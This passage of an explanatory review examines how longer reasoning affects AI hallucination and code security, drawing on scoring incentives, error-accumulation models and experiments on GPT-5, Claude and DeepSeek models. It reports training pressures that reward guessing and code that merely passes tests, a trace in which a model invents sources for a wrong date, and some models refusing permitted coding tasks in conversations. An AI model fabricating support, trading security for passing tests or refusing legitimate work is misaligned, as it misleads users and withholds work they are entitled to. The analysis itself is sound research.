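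They suppose that a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns zero. If a model has a 5% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.05 points on average and abstaining earns nothing. Guessing never scores worse on average than abstaining, however unsure the model is, so a developer who selects models by this score will tend to select models that guess.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a model that is right with probability p expects to earn

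p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points, and guessing pays only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

In a summary of the argument, Kalai and colleagues give SimpleQA results for two OpenAI reasoning models. The last row of this table adds a penalty of one point per wrong answer:

| Per 100 questions | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
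|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Abstained | 52 | 1 |
| Score without a penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a penalty | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini wins by two points on accuracy, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in the prompt, GPT-5-mini, which had abstained so often, became the more accurate of the two.

The same incentive can arise in training. Suppose a developer applies DeepSeek's method to hard factual questions, and one of the 16 outputs for a question happens to be a correct guess. Under the formula given earlier, the correct guess gets a score of about +3.9, and each of the other 15 outputs gets about −0.26, whether it is a wrong guess or an abstention. The formula penalizes wrong guesses no more than abstentions, but only guesses can earn the reward. DeepSeek's training also used other rewards,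 so this example shows the direction of one pressure, not the overall effect of the training.

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that reinforcement learning systematically makes models less likely to abstain from answering. The studies it cites disagree on whether a complete training process, which also includes training on worked examples, increases or reduces hallucination.

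This argument explains why a model might guess at any effort level, but not why the same model would guess more at high effort. One possibility is that a longer trace is more likely to produce a plausible candidate, which a model trained to guess will give as its answer. Zhao and colleagues leave the cause open.

### How errors accumulate over many steps

A birthday takes one act of recall, but a proof or a program takes many steps, and a mistake in one step can spoil the result. Suppose that a task takes 50 steps, that each is right 99% of the time, and that mistakes are independent. If the model never corrects a mistake, the chance that every step is right is

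0.99^50 ≈ 61%

If it catches and fixes four out of five mistakes, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of success rises to

0.998^50 ≈ 90%

Over 200 steps, the two figures are 13% and 67%. The effect of a longer trace therefore depends heavily on how well the model corrects itself.

The figure of four out of five may be optimistic. Hu and colleagues cite research which found that models reflecting on an answer in the trace mostly confirm it and rarely change it. They also cite research more favorable to reflection, so the question is not settled.

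To correct a mistake, a model also needs a way to detect it. It can check a sum by redoing it, or a solution by substituting it into the equation. But it has little besides its own memory to check a half-remembered date against.

A model can often recover from a failed step by abandoning its approach and starting again, whereas the calculation assumes that every step has to succeed. If the model makes three independent attempts, each with a 61% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 94%. The model benefits from the extra attempts only if it can tell which one is right.

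#### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

Splitting a problem into more steps makes each step easier but adds chances to fail, so the shortest trace is not always best. *When More is Less* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025) found that accuracy first rises and then falls as the chain of thought gets longer.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that a problem is split into n steps, and that the error rate of each step is s + d/n². Here s is the rate of random slips, which affect even easy steps, and d is the difficulty of the whole problem for this model. The chance that every step succeeds is

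(1 − s − d/n²)^n

With s = 0.002 and d = 5, this gives:

| Steps | Error rate per step | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2% | 59% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 82% |
| 200 | 0.21% | 65% |
| 500 | 0.20% | 36% |

If the reasoning has only 10 steps, each step is too hard, but with 500 steps, each is about as easy as it can get and the errors add up.

The best number of steps is about √(d/s), which is 50 in this example. A harder problem has a larger d, so it needs more steps. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) reports this pattern for several small models, whose optimal length was greater on competition problems than on grade-school math problems. A more capable model finds the same problem easier, which makes d smaller and the best trace shorter. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) derives the same prediction from a different theory. However, a more capable model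 might also make fewer slips, which would lower s and make the best trace longer. Wu and colleagues recommend adjusting the length to both the task and the model.

*Critical Thinking* (2025) reports that many models perform best at a certain reasoning length across ten tasks that require logic or keeping track of changing information. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that models produced longer traces on questions they got wrong, but this is probably because those questions were harder.

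*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing several answers to the same question. On math benchmarks, choosing the answer with the shortest trace improved accuracy by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points over choosing one at random, depending on the model. Choosing the longest reduced accuracy by 5.4 to 18.8 points across all the benchmarks. These results still do not show that length caused the errors, because a model that makes a mistake may get stuck and write more as a result.

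These studies measure whether the final answer is correct. The reasoning length that produces the most working programs may not produce the fewest vulnerabilities.

### Requirements that nobody states

The request for the ping function did not mention attackers, and the flawed version can earn full reward in training. The programmer may also accept that version once it works. If nobody checks for security at any stage, longer reasoning may make the program more likely to work but no more secure.

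If this argument is right, the correct-and-secure rate should improve with higher reasoning effort only because more programs work. Suppose that 60 of 100 programs work at low effort and 80 at high effort, and that 40% of the working programs are insecure at both settings. The number of secure working programs then rises from 36 to 48, and the number of insecure ones rises from 24 to 32.

Training that rewards code only for working could also directly favor insecure code. In BaxBench's calculator task, the easy solution is to execute the user's text as code, while a safe solution has to interpret the arithmetic itself. Suppose, hypothetically, that the easy version passes the functional tests 95% of the time and the safe version passes 70% of the time because it has more places for bugs. The easy version would then earn the reward more often, and training would make the model write it more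 often. The example doesn't show how often secure code is harder to get working.

The main counterargument is that longer reasoning gives a model room to review its work. Textbooks and security guides describe command injection repeatedly, so it isn't an arbitrary fact like a birthday. A model may know about the flaw but not think of it while writing the function. In that case the problem is compute-limited, and the information bound does not rule out an improvement. With a longer trace, the model could draft the function, consider what an attacker might enter, and rewrite it.

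*An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) gives an example of extra reasoning that improved a program's handling of unusual input. The researchers asked models to extend their reasoning on tasks they had failed. In one case, a model went from six steps to nine and added code to handle a missing file, an empty file and non-numeric columns. The new program passed the tests.

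This is one selected success, and the tests checked for the behavior that the model had missed. A model might not do the same for a flaw that no test covers. Still, a missing file and a hostile address are both inputs that programmers easily forget, so a habit of looking for one might help with the other. Reasoning models also benefited from the security reminder in BaxBench, which suggests that they had useful security knowledge that they did not always apply unprompted.

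Some security requirements depend on facts that the model does not have. For example, a company may allow managers to see every invoice and other employees to see only their own. If that rule appears in neither the prompt nor the code, more reasoning will not reveal it. The model could respond with a question or a stated assumption, but it would have no basis for choosing the right permission check. Writing the ping function safely does not require knowing who will use the program, because the safe version works equally well for everyone.

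The disagreement is therefore about how a model uses the extra reasoning when nobody mentions security. If it only works on getting the program to run, the share of working code that is insecure should stay about the same. If it also looks for attacks, that share should fall, at least for well-known flaws.

### A theorem about pass-only acceptance

*The Security Budget of Code-LLM Prompt Hardening* (Tai, 2026) proves a limit on "pass-only acceptance". This result concerns a different problem from the argument about unstated requirements, although it sounds like a proof of that argument.

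Small changes to a prompt, such as a renamed variable or an added comment, can change the code a model writes, and an attacker can exploit this. Prompt hardening tries to prevent such attacks by passing each prompt through a filter before the model sees it. Under pass-only acceptance, a developer approves a filter if the model's programs still pass the functional tests about as often as before.

Tai shows that this check can't establish that the filter works. Let p be the original prompt, p̃ the version changed by an attacker, h the filter and C the task. Then

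I(h(p); h(p̃)) ≥ H(C) − H(C | h(p)) − H(C | h(p̃))

where H(C) is the uncertainty about the task before anyone sees a prompt, and H(C | h(p)) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the filtered prompt. If the task takes three bits to identify and each filtered prompt leaves half a bit of uncertainty, the two prompts must share at least two bits. A filter that preserves the task therefore leaves a channel between the original prompt and the changed one, and the functional tests do not measure how much else gets through.

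Tai uses "Sec" for how much the model's outputs under the two prompts have in common, and states that it does not measure successful exploits or vulnerable code. The result is not about reasoning length either. A companion inequality in the same paper puts an upper limit on the sum of "Sec" and a measure of how well the model's code captures the task. That limit depends only on the tasks and the prompts, so it is the same at every effort level. A model could write the injectable ping function every time at low effort and the safe one every time at high effort without violating either inequality.

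## Experiments that vary reasoning while a model writes code

Several groups have given a model the same programming tasks with more and less reasoning to test whether longer reasoning makes its code more secure or only more likely to work. Most of their results suggest that longer reasoning makes the code slightly more secure, although the largest experiment also found the most vulnerabilities at the highest reasoning effort, where the model wrote far more code.

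### GPT-5 at four effort levels

In 2025, Sonar tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on more than 4,400 Java assignments at minimal, low, medium and high reasoning effort. It scanned the programs with SonarQube, a static analyser that it makes and sells. Sonar therefore has a commercial interest in finding flaws, and its write-up ends by recommending rigorous static analysis.

The figures below appear in *How reasoning impacts LLM coding models*, Security Boulevard's republished copy of the post. The density in the fourth row can be calculated from the two rows above it.

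| | Minimal | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 75.4% | 80.5% | 82.0% | 81.8% |
| Lines of code | 490,010 | 561,325 | 611,112 | 727,154 |
| Issues of all kinds | 13,057 | 13,887 | 16,629 | 19,968 |
| Issues per thousand lines | 26.6 | 24.7 | 27.2 | 27.5 |
| Issues per passing task | 3.90 | 3.88 | 4.57 | 5.50 |

Most of the gain in correctness came from raising effort from minimal to low. High effort did no better than medium, although a full run cost $189, compared with $64 at medium. The pass rate was measured on only 543 of the tasks, all from two standard sets of short programming problems.

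From minimal to high effort, the number of issues rose by 53% and the amount of code by 48%, so the density of issues hardly changed. Most of these issues are unrelated to security. In *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025) used the same analyser on 4,442 Java assignments completed by five other models and counted bugs, vulnerabilities and "code smells", which are signs that code will be hard to maintain.

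The published values in the last row of the table match the total number of issues divided by 4,442 times the pass rate. That total includes issues in programs that failed, so the row is easy to misread as the number of issues in programs that passed. The calculation also applies the pass rate on 543 tasks to all the others. Dividing by all 4,442 tasks instead gives 2.9 issues per task at minimal effort and 4.5 at high effort.

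### How the vulnerabilities changed

Sonar reports vulnerabilities only as percentages by category. Flaws in handling input and output (I/O) errors, such as ignoring a failed attempt to read a file, rose from 30% of vulnerabilities at minimal effort to 44% at high effort. This share could have risen because these flaws became more common or because other flaws became rarer.

The percentages are precise enough to recover the counts. At high effort, for example, every percentage corresponds to a whole number out of 73, such as 43.84% (32/73) and 6.85% (5/73). The smallest totals that fit are 60, 49, 59 and 73 vulnerabilities, from minimal to high effort. A multiple of a total would also fit, but only if all the counts at that level shared a common factor, which is unlikely.

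| Vulnerability | Minimal | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal and injection | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Misconfigured cryptography | 14 | 12 | 6 | 5 |
| Inadequate I/O error handling | 18 | 25 | 21 | 32 |
| Missing certificate checks | 5 | 4 | 13 | 11 |
| Hard-coded credentials | 3 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| XML external entities | 6 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Other | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 60 | 49 | 59 | 73 |
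| Total per thousand lines | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Path traversal lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, for example by requesting `../../passwords.txt`. A program that skips certificate checks may send data to an impostor's server. An XML external entity flaw lets an attacker use an XML document to make the program load other files.

I/O error-handling flaws rose from 18 to 32, faster than the amount of code grew. Missing certificate checks, hard-coded credentials and XML flaws together rose from 14 to 31. Path traversal and injection flaws, the category that includes the flaw in the ping function, fell from 12 to none, and cryptography mistakes fell from 14 to 5.

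Sonar's counts only partly support its conclusion that medium and high effort produce more secure code but introduce subtler flaws. At higher effort, GPT-5 made some well-known mistakes less often and others more often. The total was lowest at low effort (60) and highest at high effort (73), but chance could easily explain that difference, even if each vulnerability were independent of the rest.

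The severity ratings make the increase look less worrying. Vulnerabilities with the two highest ratings, "blocker" and "critical", number 40 at minimal effort, 24 at low, 37 at medium and 40 at high. High effort therefore produced as many serious vulnerabilities as minimal effort, in almost 50% more code. Those rated minor number 18, 25, 21 and 33, which almost exactly matches the counts for I/O error handling, so the additional I/O flaws are probably minor.

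Ordinary bugs changed in a similar way. Control-flow mistakes, such as a wrong condition in a loop, fell from 24% to 13% of bugs. Concurrency bugs, which occur when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, rose from 20% to 38%. Sonar attributes the rise to GPT-5 attempting more complex programs with several threads. Attackers can exploit some concurrency bugs, although SonarQube did not class these as vulnerabilities.

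SonarQube found fewer than two vulnerabilities per 100 tasks at every level, probably because most short exercises give a model little opportunity to write one. Static analysers miss many flaws, so the true numbers may be higher and may follow a different pattern across levels.

Sonar's *New data on code quality* reports that newer models with higher pass rates, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, tend to write longer and more complex code. Because it compares different models, it does not show whether reasoning is the cause.

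### Infrastructure code with and without extended thinking

Shaw had Claude Opus 4.6 write infrastructure-as-code files for 100 scenarios under three conditions: writing the file directly, following a prompt to reason step by step before the code, and using extended thinking, Anthropic's built-in reasoning mode. Three static analysers checked the files, and Shaw divided the number of problems by the number of declared resources. He also compared GPT-5 with and without its high-effort setting.

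| Change | Simple scenarios | Complex scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Claude: direct answer to extended thinking | −13.2% (p = 0.012) | −14.2% (p = 0.176) |
| Claude: step-by-step prompt to extended thinking | −12.0% (p = 0.0013) | −16.9% (p = 0.209) |
| Claude: direct answer to step-by-step prompt | −1.3% (p = 0.238) | −4.8% (p = 0.751) |
| GPT-5: standard to high effort | −10.2% (p = 0.153) | +2.0% (p = 0.701) |

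The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the change had no effect. Extended thinking lowered the density of flaws on simple scenarios, and the step-by-step prompt made almost no difference. Claude's results on the complex scenarios were similar, but they came from only about half as many pairs of files, so chance could explain them.

GPT-5 showed no clear effect from reasoning. Shaw labels its standard version as having no reasoning, but the model's lowest reasoning setting in Sonar's test was "minimal", so the standard version probably reasoned to some extent. That would make the two GPT-5 versions harder to tell apart.

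Reasoning probably did not cause the improvement in Claude's files, because Claude reasoned very little in these runs. On simple scenarios, the typical reasoning trace was about one sentence long in an 886-token response, which leaves little room to review a design for attacks. On complex scenarios, reasoning made up less than 1% of the output. The higher temperature of these runs may also explain some of the difference.

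The finding that the step-by-step prompt does not help also depends on the method of analysis. When Shaw compared all 12 model configurations and corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the differences between versions of the same model remained significant. A separate analysis of the same files modelled the number of problems per resource and found a rate 27% lower with the step-by-step prompt than with direct answers (95% confidence interval 1% to 46% lower).

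Another difficulty is that 52 of the 100 scenarios, including 43 of the 60 simple ones, asked for something insecure, such as a server with an open remote-login port. If a model follows such a request, an analyser will flag the file. Shaw points out that the comparison is fair because the prompts were the same in every mode. But a lower density could mean that Claude followed fewer of these requests or added protections around them. It does not show that Claude would choose safer settings when the user leaves the choice open.

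Even if reasoning caused the whole 13% reduction, it would not make these files as secure as human-written ones. Among files of similar size, every model configuration had 3.2 to 3.9 times the density of flaws in the human files. This ratio is only a rough guide because the people who wrote those files were not working from the same scenarios.

### Security tests on single requests and conversations

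Static analysers counted the flaws in both of these experiments. Rawal and colleagues instead ran the code against functional and security tests. Their benchmark, MT-Sec, takes 792 programming tasks from SecCodePLT and BaxBench. Each task comes as a single request and as three different conversations of three requests each:

- In expansion, the user adds features one at a time. For example, the user asks for a function that runs a system command, then for support for one argument, and finally for any number of arguments.
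- In editing, the user changes their mind. The user first asks for a fixed command and later for one that the caller can choose.
- In refactoring, the user asks the model to reorganize working code, for example into smaller functions.

The tests check only the code at the end of the conversation. Every version of a task ends with the same goal, so Rawal and colleagues could use the same tests for all versions.

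The tests covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1, and DeepSeek-V3. The table gives the share of outputs that were both correct and secure. The figure in brackets is the share of working code that was insecure, derived from the test results.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | 44.7% (20%) | 43.3% (23%) | 44.4% (19%) | 39.8% (20%) |
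| Expansion | 30.2% (32%) | 29.0% (31%) | 25.5% (35%) | 26.1% (33%) |
| Editing | 39.0% (25%) | 36.4% (28%) | 36.8% (22%) | 37.0% (27%) |
| Refactoring | 44.7% (21%) | 40.7% (22%) | 39.5% (20%) | 40.3% (20%) |

Claude's correct-and-secure rate was 1.2 to 4.0 points higher with thinking in all four settings. On single requests, almost the same share of programs worked in both modes (55.8% with thinking and 55.9% without), but fewer of them were insecure with thinking. This is what we would expect if the model used some of its reasoning to avoid attacks. However, the difference is only 12 insecure programs out of 792 tasks, and it might not appear in another run.

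Expansion was the exception. Thinking helped Claude produce more working programs, but the share that were insecure rose slightly, from 31% to 32%. The number of working but insecure programs per 100 tasks rose from 12.9 to 13.9. The change is too small to show that thinking did harm here, but there is no sign of a security benefit either.

The DeepSeek models show a different pattern. On single requests, R1 wrote more working programs than V3, but the insecure share was almost the same. This fits the prediction that reasoning helps programs work without making them safer. In the conversations, R1 wrote programs that were both correct and secure slightly less often than V3 did.

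The DeepSeek comparison is weaker evidence about reasoning than the Claude 3.7 Sonnet comparison, in which only the reasoning mode changed. R1 and V3 also differ in other parts of their training, and those differences could explain why R1 did better on single requests but no better in conversations.

Rawal and colleagues also tested Alibaba's small Qwen3 models with and without thinking. At all four sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), thinking raised the correct-and-secure rate on single requests by 0.6 to 3.8 percentage points. The share of tasks with working but insecure code fell from 11.3% to 9.6% in the smallest model and barely changed in the other three. Even with thinking, these models wrote working and secure code for fewer than a quarter of the tasks.

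Changing from single requests to expansion lowered Claude's correct-and-secure rate by more than 14 points with or without thinking, a much larger effect than that of turning on thinking. Rawal and colleagues also tested several models on part of the benchmark after replacing the first two requests with unrelated ones. Most models then did about as well as on single requests, so the length of the conversation alone does not explain the drop.

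Some reasoning models also completed tasks given as single requests but refused the same tasks in conversations. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a safe function for evaluating arithmetic but refused when the user extended the task to running Python scripts under the same safety rules. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 2.7% of the time, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 refused 0.8%. Each refusal lowers the correct-and-secure rate without adding insecure code. Both models were reasoning in these tests, so the figures do not show whether reasoning caused the refusals.

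### Coding agents

Developers increasingly use models through coding agents, programs that let a model read files, edit them and run commands over many steps. Rawal and colleagues tested GPT-5 on the same single requests both alone and through three agents.

| | Working programs | Correct-and-secure rate | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 62.3% | 51.4% | 17% |
| With Aider | 67.8% | 53.0% | 22% |
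| With Codex | 65.2% | 50.1% | 23% |
| With OpenHands | 70.5% | 52.5% | 26% |

All three agents produced more working programs, but most or all of the increase was in insecure ones. OpenHands produced 8.2 more working programs per 100 tasks, and 7.1 more that worked but were insecure. This may be because an agent can run a program and see that it fails, but gets no such signal when the program is insecure. The theoretical argument about unstated requirements predicts this kind of result.

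The agents did worse in conversations. On expansion tasks, GPT-5's code was both correct and secure 34.9% of the time when the model worked alone, and between 25.7% and 29.0% of the time with an agent. Rawal and colleagues found that the agents sometimes mixed up files or wrote to the wrong one, and that these mistakes built up from one request to the next.

These results show that extra steps can increase the number of working programs without making the programs safer. They do not isolate the effect of longer reasoning, because using an agent also changes the instructions and the available tools.

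Datadog Security Labs' *Putting models to the secure coding test* compares coding agents building whole applications in default mode and in plan mode, where the agent drafts a plan before writing code. In default mode, the model Composer 2.5 wrote an upload check that accepted files with a falsified type. It also tried to install a package with eight serious known vulnerabilities, but a separate security tool blocked the installation. Plan mode changes how the agent works, so switching it on is not the same as changing its reasoning effort. Datadog sells security products.

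### Different errors in industrial code

Longer reasoning can also change how a program fails. In *IndustryCode*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 125 programming problems, divided into 579 smaller ones, from fields such as finance and aerospace. They classified how Doubao-1.6, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, failed with and without thinking.

| Type of failure | Without thinking | With thinking |
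|---|---|---|
| Reasoning failure | 11.8% | 0.8% |
| Context confusion | 1.9% | 29.2% |
| Misunderstood problem | 15.0% | 30.4% |
| Hallucination | 8.7% | 12.4% |
| Syntax error | 4.4% | 9.4% |
| Truncated code | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Sum | 43.0% | 84.1% |

Context confusion means that other text gets into the code. For example, Doubao copied background information about a vegetation index into a C++ program without marking it as a comment, so the program could not compile. Zeng and colleagues interpret the table as showing a trade-off in which thinking removes logical errors but makes the model worse at following instructions and producing precise code.

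However, they do not say what total the percentages are based on. If it is all failures, more than half of the failures without thinking would fit none of the listed types. If it is all the smaller problems, at least 84.1% of the programs written with thinking would have failed, unless some programs were counted under several types. But Doubao's reported accuracy with thinking was 27.7%, so only 72.3% could have failed.

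The apparent rise in hallucination depends on the denominator. As a share of all listed failures, hallucination falls from 20% without thinking to 15% with it, so the table cannot show whether Doubao hallucinated more often with thinking. The increase in context confusion is more convincing because it is large under either calculation.

Zeng and colleagues also use "hallucination" differently from how it is used for factual answers. Their meaning includes code that relies on invented functions. Such code usually fails when someone runs it, whereas a false date in an answer gives no error message. They did not run security tests, so their results do not show how many vulnerabilities the programs contained.

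One of their explanations does not match the code they print. They argue that thinking led Doubao to replace signed integers with unsigned ones in an image file's header, which would break the image height field, but that field is still a signed integer in the printed code.

Their accuracy figures are also mixed. Doubao's overall accuracy on the smaller problems rose from 24.4% to 27.7% with thinking, but this figure weights all four programming languages equally. Only 3 of the 125 main problems use Stata, a statistics package, and Doubao's accuracy in Stata rose from 0% to 33.3%. If Stata is excluded, the average falls with thinking from 32.6% to 25.8%, mainly because accuracy in MATLAB, a language for numerical computing, dropped from 46.4% to 15.7%.

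Zeng and colleagues report an average gain of 4.7 points from thinking, but they include only the models that improved. Of the six pairs of models they compare with and without thinking, four improved, while Kimi K2 lost 9.2 points and Qwen3-Max lost 6.6. The average over all six is a gain of about 0.5 points. Some pairs may be separately trained models, so even this average may not measure the effect of reasoning alone.

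### More reasoning and working Python code

*Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (Huang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better controlled experiment on correctness. The researchers turned reasoning on and off in one model, Qwen3-32B, and gave it the same 866 Python tasks five times in each mode. The tasks came from three benchmarks. Two involve writing new functions, and the third, BugsInPy, involves fixing real bugs in open-source projects.

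| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Median reasoning tokens | Runs with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Pro | 71.1% | 76.5% | 3,318 | 2 of 5 |
| MBPP Pro | 68.1% | 69.5% | 2,221 | 0 of 5 |
| BugsInPy | 3.5% | 7.9% | 3,469 | 4 of 5 |

Reasoning helped on two of the benchmarks and made little or no difference on the third, MBPP Pro, where the 95% confidence interval for the average change runs from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 3.6. On BugsInPy, the success rate more than doubled, but the model still fixed fewer than one in ten bugs.

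Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model needed its whole trace. They kept only the first half of each stored trace and had Qwen3-32B, with reasoning off, write a new program from it. These programs were not significantly less correct than programs written from the full trace. Traces from three other models gave the same result. In most cases the programs from shortened traces did slightly worse, so a small loss remains possible.

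In one example, the model used 7,430 reasoning tokens to write a 12-line function that finds the two closest numbers in a list. After writing the complete function in the trace, the model continued for another 211 tokens. Much of a long trace may therefore add little, at least to correctness.

The length of a trace is also a poor measure of how the model used it. Huang and colleagues labelled passages in 104 traces by hand. When the models wrote new functions, they checked a proposed answer in 34% of the passages, for instance by trying examples or unusual inputs. When they fixed bugs, they checked an answer in only 5%, and in most passages they located the fault or planned the repair. None of the six labels was specifically for security, so these figures do not show how often the models considered an attacker.

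Huang and colleagues did not test security, so it is an open question how many of the additional working programs were also secure.

### Counts, rates and the three claims

The experiments support the claim that reasoning models write insecure code. With thinking on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced a working but insecure program for 11.1% of single requests, and GPT-5 still wrote vulnerable code at high reasoning effort.

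These experiments offer little evidence that reasoning models write more insecure code than comparable models without reasoning. Only the comparison of DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 tests this directly, and neither model was consistently more secure.

The evidence is mixed, but most of it suggests that the same model writes more secure code when it reasons longer. With thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the small Qwen3 models somewhat more often wrote code that both worked and was secure, and Claude Opus 4.6 had fewer flaws per resource. The main evidence that longer reasoning makes code less secure comes from Sonar's experiment, where the result depends on the measure. When GPT-5's reasoning effort was raised from minimal to high, its vulnerabilities rose from about 1.4 to 1.6 per 100 tasks but fell from 0.12 to 0.10 per thousand lines of code.

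The count per task matters more to a developer who uses every program the model writes. By that count, high effort was slightly worse overall and no worse for serious vulnerabilities. The density matters more to someone choosing between two programs of similar size.

The security experiments also cannot show whether a model that already reasons writes code that better resists attacks when it reasons for longer. Sonar tested four effort levels but relied on a static analyser. Rawal and colleagues ran security tests but only turned thinking on or off. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

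## Experiments that vary reasoning while a model answers factual questions

Switching reasoning on usually helps a model recall more facts, but making it reason for longer adds few correct answers. In several models, longer reasoning also adds many wrong answers, mostly because the models answer questions they would otherwise decline.

### Fourteen models at different reasoning lengths

Zhao and colleagues ran the broadest test of reasoning length. They tested 14 reasoning models between June 2025 and March 2026 and gave them no access to search or documents. The test used 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric and 824 from FRAMES, whose questions often require a model to combine several facts. One asks which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died.

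Six of the models have effort levels. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 accept a token budget, which the researchers set between 256 and 4,096 tokens. For the other five, which are open models, the researchers inserted "Wait" up to 12 times. Two of these are from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and three are "R1-Distill" models, which DeepSeek made by training smaller models on R1's outputs.

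Longer reasoning did little to improve accuracy. o4-mini's accuracy stayed almost the same on all three benchmarks while its reasoning tokens rose more than eightfold. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 percentage points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, but did not improve further at high effort. The two Gemini models gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA between 256 and 1,024 tokens, but the 256-token budget had often cut their reasoning short.

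The hallucination rate changed much more. These are the changes on SimpleQA as reasoning got longer:

| Model | Change in hallucination rate (points) |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +25 |
| GPT-5 mini | more than +15 |
| o3-mini | +12 |
| GPT-5 | +9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | more than +5 |
| Grok-3 mini | −4.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | more than −12 |

GPT-5 mini's rate rose as its average trace grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. The other OpenAI models in the table used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at the highest setting as at the lowest. With 800 questions, the standard error of a difference between two independent runs is at most 2.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain rises of 9 to 25 points. It could more easily explain Grok-3 mini's fall of 4.4 points, but that model's rate also fell by 8.0 points on FACTS Parametric and by 1.7 on FRAMES. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B improved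 more, but still gave more wrong answers than other open models in the test, such as Qwen3-8B.

The prompt told all the models except GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 to answer only when sure. In a separate run, the researchers removed this instruction for several other models. The hallucination rate then exceeded 90% for Qwen3-8B and 70% for o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and longer reasoning did not consistently lower it for any model. Telling a model to answer only when sure therefore matters at least as much as the effort setting, and a model that follows this instruction at low effort may follow it less at high effort.

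### Willingness to answer

To find out why the rates changed, Zhao and colleagues compared each model's answers to the same questions at two reasoning levels. When a model hallucinated on a question at only one level, they checked what it had done at the other.

For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95.0% of the new hallucinations at high effort were on questions the model had declined at low effort, and the other 5% were on questions it had answered correctly. On the other two benchmarks, over 85% of the new hallucinations were on previously declined questions. Where hallucinations became rarer, the models mostly declined questions they had previously answered wrongly. When Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer on SimpleQA, it declined the question 93.1% of the time and answered correctly 6.9% of the time. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B declined in 88.8% of such cases.

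Longer reasoning therefore seldom made models lose knowledge they could already use. It mainly made some models more likely to answer and others less likely.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many of GPT-5's extra answers were correct. At low effort, the model got 41.4% of SimpleQA questions right and 14.9% wrong. Its F-score, which combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones, stayed near 52% as its reasoning tokens rose tenfold. If wrong answers rose by nine points, an F-score near 52% implies that correct answers rose by only about two, so about nine of the roughly 11 additional answers per 100 questions were wrong. Low effort would be better for a user who copies answers into an essay, though someone who checks every answer might still want the two additional correct ones.

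In at least one model, part of the change occurs because a low token budget stops the model before it reaches an answer. When asked for the amount of a bail bond, Gemini 2.5 Flash used up its 256-token budget while still planning how to find the figure, and answered "I don't know". With 512 tokens, the summary of its reasoning included the claim that CNN, *The New York Times* and court documents all reported $2 million. The correct amount was $3,000, and the model had not consulted any of those sources. The lower budget prevented a hallucination in this case, but that is little evidence of better judgment at low effort.

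The researchers also used the extra computation for separate attempts, sampling up to 15 answers per question from five models and taking the most common one. Accuracy again rose little for most models, but this time hallucinations fell for all five, by about 8 points for GPT-5 mini and by more than 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Most of the reduction came from abstention. This supports the earlier argument that independent attempts can reveal a model's uncertainty.

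Every SimpleQA question has an answer, so declining is never the best outcome. Other tests include questions with no answer, such as one about the second wife of a man who married only once, and the model should decline these or point out the problem. The survey *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work suggesting that models fine-tuned for reasoning may decline unanswerable questions less often. Such results compare differently trained models, so they concern the effect of training and don't show what longer reasoning does within one model.

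### How a guess gathers invented support

The gpt-oss-20b trace described earlier shows how a longer search through memory can end in a confident error. The question was what year John Mylopoulos, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, became a fellow of the AAAI. The correct answer is 1993.

At low effort, the trace is only a few lines long. It mentions 2011, 2012 and 2014, leans toward 2012, notes that the model is uncertain and ends with "I don't know".

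At high effort, the trace starts with a different guess, 2008, and then moves to 2004. It includes the false claim that the AAAI began naming fellows in 2001, which rules out the correct year. The trace contains no later check of this date. It then moves to 2005, back to 2008, and on to the guess that Mylopoulos became a fellow "maybe in 2005".

The support for 2005 then becomes more specific:

- The trace produces a sentence that the model supposedly once read, which gives 2005 as the year.
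- It suggests that his CV "maybe" has an entry for the fellowship with that date.
- It states that the list on the AAAI's website includes him under 2005.
- It quotes the supposed entry in that list, complete with his university and country.

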